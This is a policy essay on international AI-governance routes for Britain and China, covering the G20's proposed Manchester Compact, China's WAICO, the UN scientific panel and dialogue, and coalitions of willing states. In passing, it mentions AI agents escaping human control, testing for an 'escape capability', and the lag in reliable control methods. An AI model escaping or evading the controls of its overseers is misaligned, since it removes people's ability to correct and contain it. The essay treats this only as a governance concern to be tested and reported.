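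In November 2008 the G20's leaders set up four working groups, each co-chaired by officials from an advanced and an emerging economy. The groups reported before the London summit of April 2009, where leaders created the Financial Stability Board, an international body that includes China. Bank supervisors then negotiated detailed standards elsewhere. One of these, Basel III, requires a bank's core capital to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets.

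China's banking regulator applied that minimum standard through its own rules, and the European Union, which then included Britain, applied it through legislation. Reviewers from other countries compared both sets of rules with the standard and graded China's "compliant" in 2013 and the EU's "materially non-compliant" in 2014. Different legal systems could therefore apply the same standard, and outsiders could check whether they had.

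The method may not work well for AI. A bank's capital is a number, and supervisors already had the legal power to demand the accounts behind it. Nobody has agreed on a comparable measure of a model's danger, and AISI cannot demand to see a model. The United States also hosted the first crisis summit and wanted a result, whereas Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press.

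Progress since the speech has been quick, at least in announcements. On 30 November Burnham gave the agreement he wants a name, the Manchester Compact, and listed its four guardrails: human control of AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public benefit. 10 Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. It also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, but did not say whether these included China. If Britain let Chinese scientists use even AISI's less sensitive testing methods, Beijing would have more reason to believe that Burnham was an honest broker.

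The leaders are due to settle the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos. Under the two-stage plan it describes, Britain would first seek consensus on technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it.

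Politico's sources expected little from the Miami summit, where no separate session on technology was planned. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for British prime ministers at the G20, said officials usually use meetings in the preceding winter and in March to work out what a summit might agree. Andrew Strait, who left AISI in August, thought fully developed standards would take years. One Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted. The complaint is anonymous, but it is consistent with reports that Burnham's team finished the four guardrails only the weekend before he announced them.

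King Charles has meanwhile tried to involve AI companies. On 4 December he launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended, but the article mentions no Chinese developer. The principles are not intended to shape future regulation. They may help Britain win American companies' support for the compact, but they do nothing to involve Chinese companies.

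The Carolina Principles, which the leaders were also due to adopt in December, need not block the compact, because ministers left room for new rules on "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address". British negotiators could argue that an AI system which improves itself without human direction raises such considerations.

Regulatory differences would become a problem when negotiators tried to define the third guardrail precisely. A Chinese negotiator could argue that the CAC already provides the check, because it is independent of the developers whose tests it reviews. A British negotiator might reply that a regulator which also enforces political censorship is not an independent expert. The Chinese side could answer that AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office and needs developers' permission to test their models. They could avoid the argument by agreeing on what a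 check must include, such as access to the model before release and a written record of the method, rather than on who carries it out.

### WAICO and Britain's absence

China has its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a background paper for a discussion among AI policy experts later that month, describes WAICO as part of an alternative Chinese structure for governing AI. Participants observed that few African countries and no Western ones had signed, so Britain was not a founder.

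WAICO's main stated purpose is development. Cheung and Wang describe its aim as closing the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries, mainly by giving developing countries access to models. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency published an action plan with eight areas of cooperation, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. Safety is therefore on the agenda, but Chinese officials have presented WAICO as a platform for cooperation, not an inspection body. Some participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues dismissed the launch as being for show and lacking clear commitments. They spoke anonymously at an event organised by Western think tanks, only days after the signing.

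Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created a decade earlier to lend for development. The comparison is useful for Britain, which joined the bank as a founding member in 2015 despite American objections. British officials argued that they could influence the bank's standards better from inside.

The same argument is weaker for joining WAICO. A bank's shareholders vote on loans that would not exist without it, whereas British companies can already download the open models that WAICO promotes. Joining would also be riskier now, because AISI's access to unreleased models depends on American goodwill. Britain could instead ask to observe WAICO's work on security, or AISI could offer to explain its testing methods there. Chatham House sees WAICO as a Chinese counterweight to the United States and recommends that Britain rely on AISI's technical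 credibility rather than compete over who may have which models.

None of these reasons for staying outside concerns the difference between British and Chinese AI law. Judging by WAICO's published aims, its founders do not have to copy the Interim Measures to receive Chinese help.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Britain and China have both raised AI at the United Nations. Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the subject in July 2023. A year later, China led a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. These choices reflect the two governments' priorities at the time, which were international security for Britain and access to AI for China.

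The UN has two new AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions of the world and assesses the evidence, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners to discuss that evidence. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states.

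The panel presented its first report there. The report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. The panel's chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they feared recommendations would politicise the evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, takes the same approach.

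Before the dialogue, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A British proposal on loss of control would therefore compete for attention with requests for computers and training, which China has made central to its diplomacy. Britain could get further by combining safety with capacity-building, for example by helping developing countries learn to test models.

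Tanner and colleagues report that CAICT, a Chinese institute, launched a related initiative that week at a Geneva summit organised by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The initiative invites organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks for AI models. AISI, which is offering its own expertise to foreign governments, could respond by comparing a few harmless benchmarks with CAICT. Otherwise, the two offers might produce separate collections of tests.

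On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, encouraged frontier developers and safety institutes to work with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He cannot require them to do so. The panel's mandate lasts three years, but the dialogue's covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless governments renew that mandate, the dialogue will end six months before the Manchester summit.

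### What each route offers Britain and China

| Route | Membership | Mandate | Technical evidence | Power to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Britain and China both attend | Depends on the host | International AI Safety Report | None |
| G20 | Britain, China and the United States | Agreement among leaders, by consensus | AISI's planned standards | None for AI, though members could add peer review |
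| WAICO | China, but not Britain | Development and cooperation | Chinese models and expertise | None announced |
| UN scientific panel | Experts from every region | Assess evidence without advising on policy | Published research and voluntary contributions | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Every UN member | Discussion, with one session left | The panel's reports | None |
| Institution proposed in the Call | Potentially every UN member | Standards, verification and emergency meetings | Whatever access states grant | Verification, if states agree |

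The G20 looks like the most useful existing body for agreeing on a first common duty. It is small enough to negotiate one and includes the governments that could restrain the leading developers. The UN has wider membership and a better claim to legitimacy, but its panel depends on evidence that others choose to provide. The institution proposed in the Call does not exist, but it would be stronger than either.

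As a broker, Britain would contribute evidence. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, call AISI the anchor of Britain's role in AI diplomacy. But the interruption in September showed that Britain can see one side's models only with that side's permission, so it will find it hard to convince the other side that the evidence is complete.

Britain could make its evidence easier to trust by basing its draft standards on models that anyone can download, but the standards might be less relevant to the strongest closed models.

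### Everyone at the table, or only the willing

People who favour inclusive bodies can point out that a dangerous model can cause harm across a coalition's borders, and that two countries hold most of the world's AI computing power. The UN panel's report estimates that the United States has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries together the remaining 10%. An agreement that excluded both the United States and China, as the Call did at its launch, could directly cover at most a tenth of this capacity. Adding the United States would raise the limit to 85% but still leave out China, whose developers make most of the leading open-weight models.

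Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, is more hopeful about the G20. His team examined 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none used the language of race or rivalry when discussing AI governance. Every presidency, democratic or authoritarian, described AI as a matter for cooperation.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because diplomats write G20 texts by consensus, and a Chinese or American delegation would delete a sentence that called its country a rival. The documents therefore show what governments were willing to say jointly, not how they behaved. In 2025, after the period Turobov studied, the United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit and refused to join its declaration, which dealt with AI, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* recounts. The other members could go ahead on development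 without the United States, but a compact on frontier models would achieve much less if it did not take part.

Small groups can work faster and share more. Britain and Canada already have a channel for sensitive reports, and Canada's AI minister convened like-minded ministers on 18 September, three days before the launch of the Call. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the G20 plan would need something close to a "coalition of the willing". Its members could agree to test for an escape capability next spring, while the full G20 was still negotiating terminology.

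Moving quickly helps Britain and its allies only if other countries later adopt the result. If their incident form asked for the developer's security contacts and details of unpatched software flaws, China would probably reject the whole form, including the harmless questions about what the agent had done. The coalition could split the form into a basic part that every G20 member could see and amend, and a sensitive part that only trusted partners would exchange. Chinese officials would then have a reason to use the common definitions, and Britain would not have to show them its security weaknesses.

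A coalition could also become a bloc. Britain has joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Several participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together encourage countries to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) already presents the G20 ministers' statement as Trump's answer to WAICO, although China also agreed to that statement.

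Countries can join more than one institution, so having several need not divide them. Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to Pax Silica and also signed the Call, which the United States did not sign. Competition between institutions may also bring developing countries better offers. The risk of division is greater when rival bodies write technical standards for the same thing. Participants in the same discussion thought that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents, and noted that even New York and California had needed to coordinate their definitions of an AI incident.

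Britain and China have not yet written much law on agents, so they have few differences to reconcile. Their rules could come into conflict if each country bases them on the standard of the camp it cooperates with. An agent's escape might then count as an incident in Britain but as a routine test failure in China.
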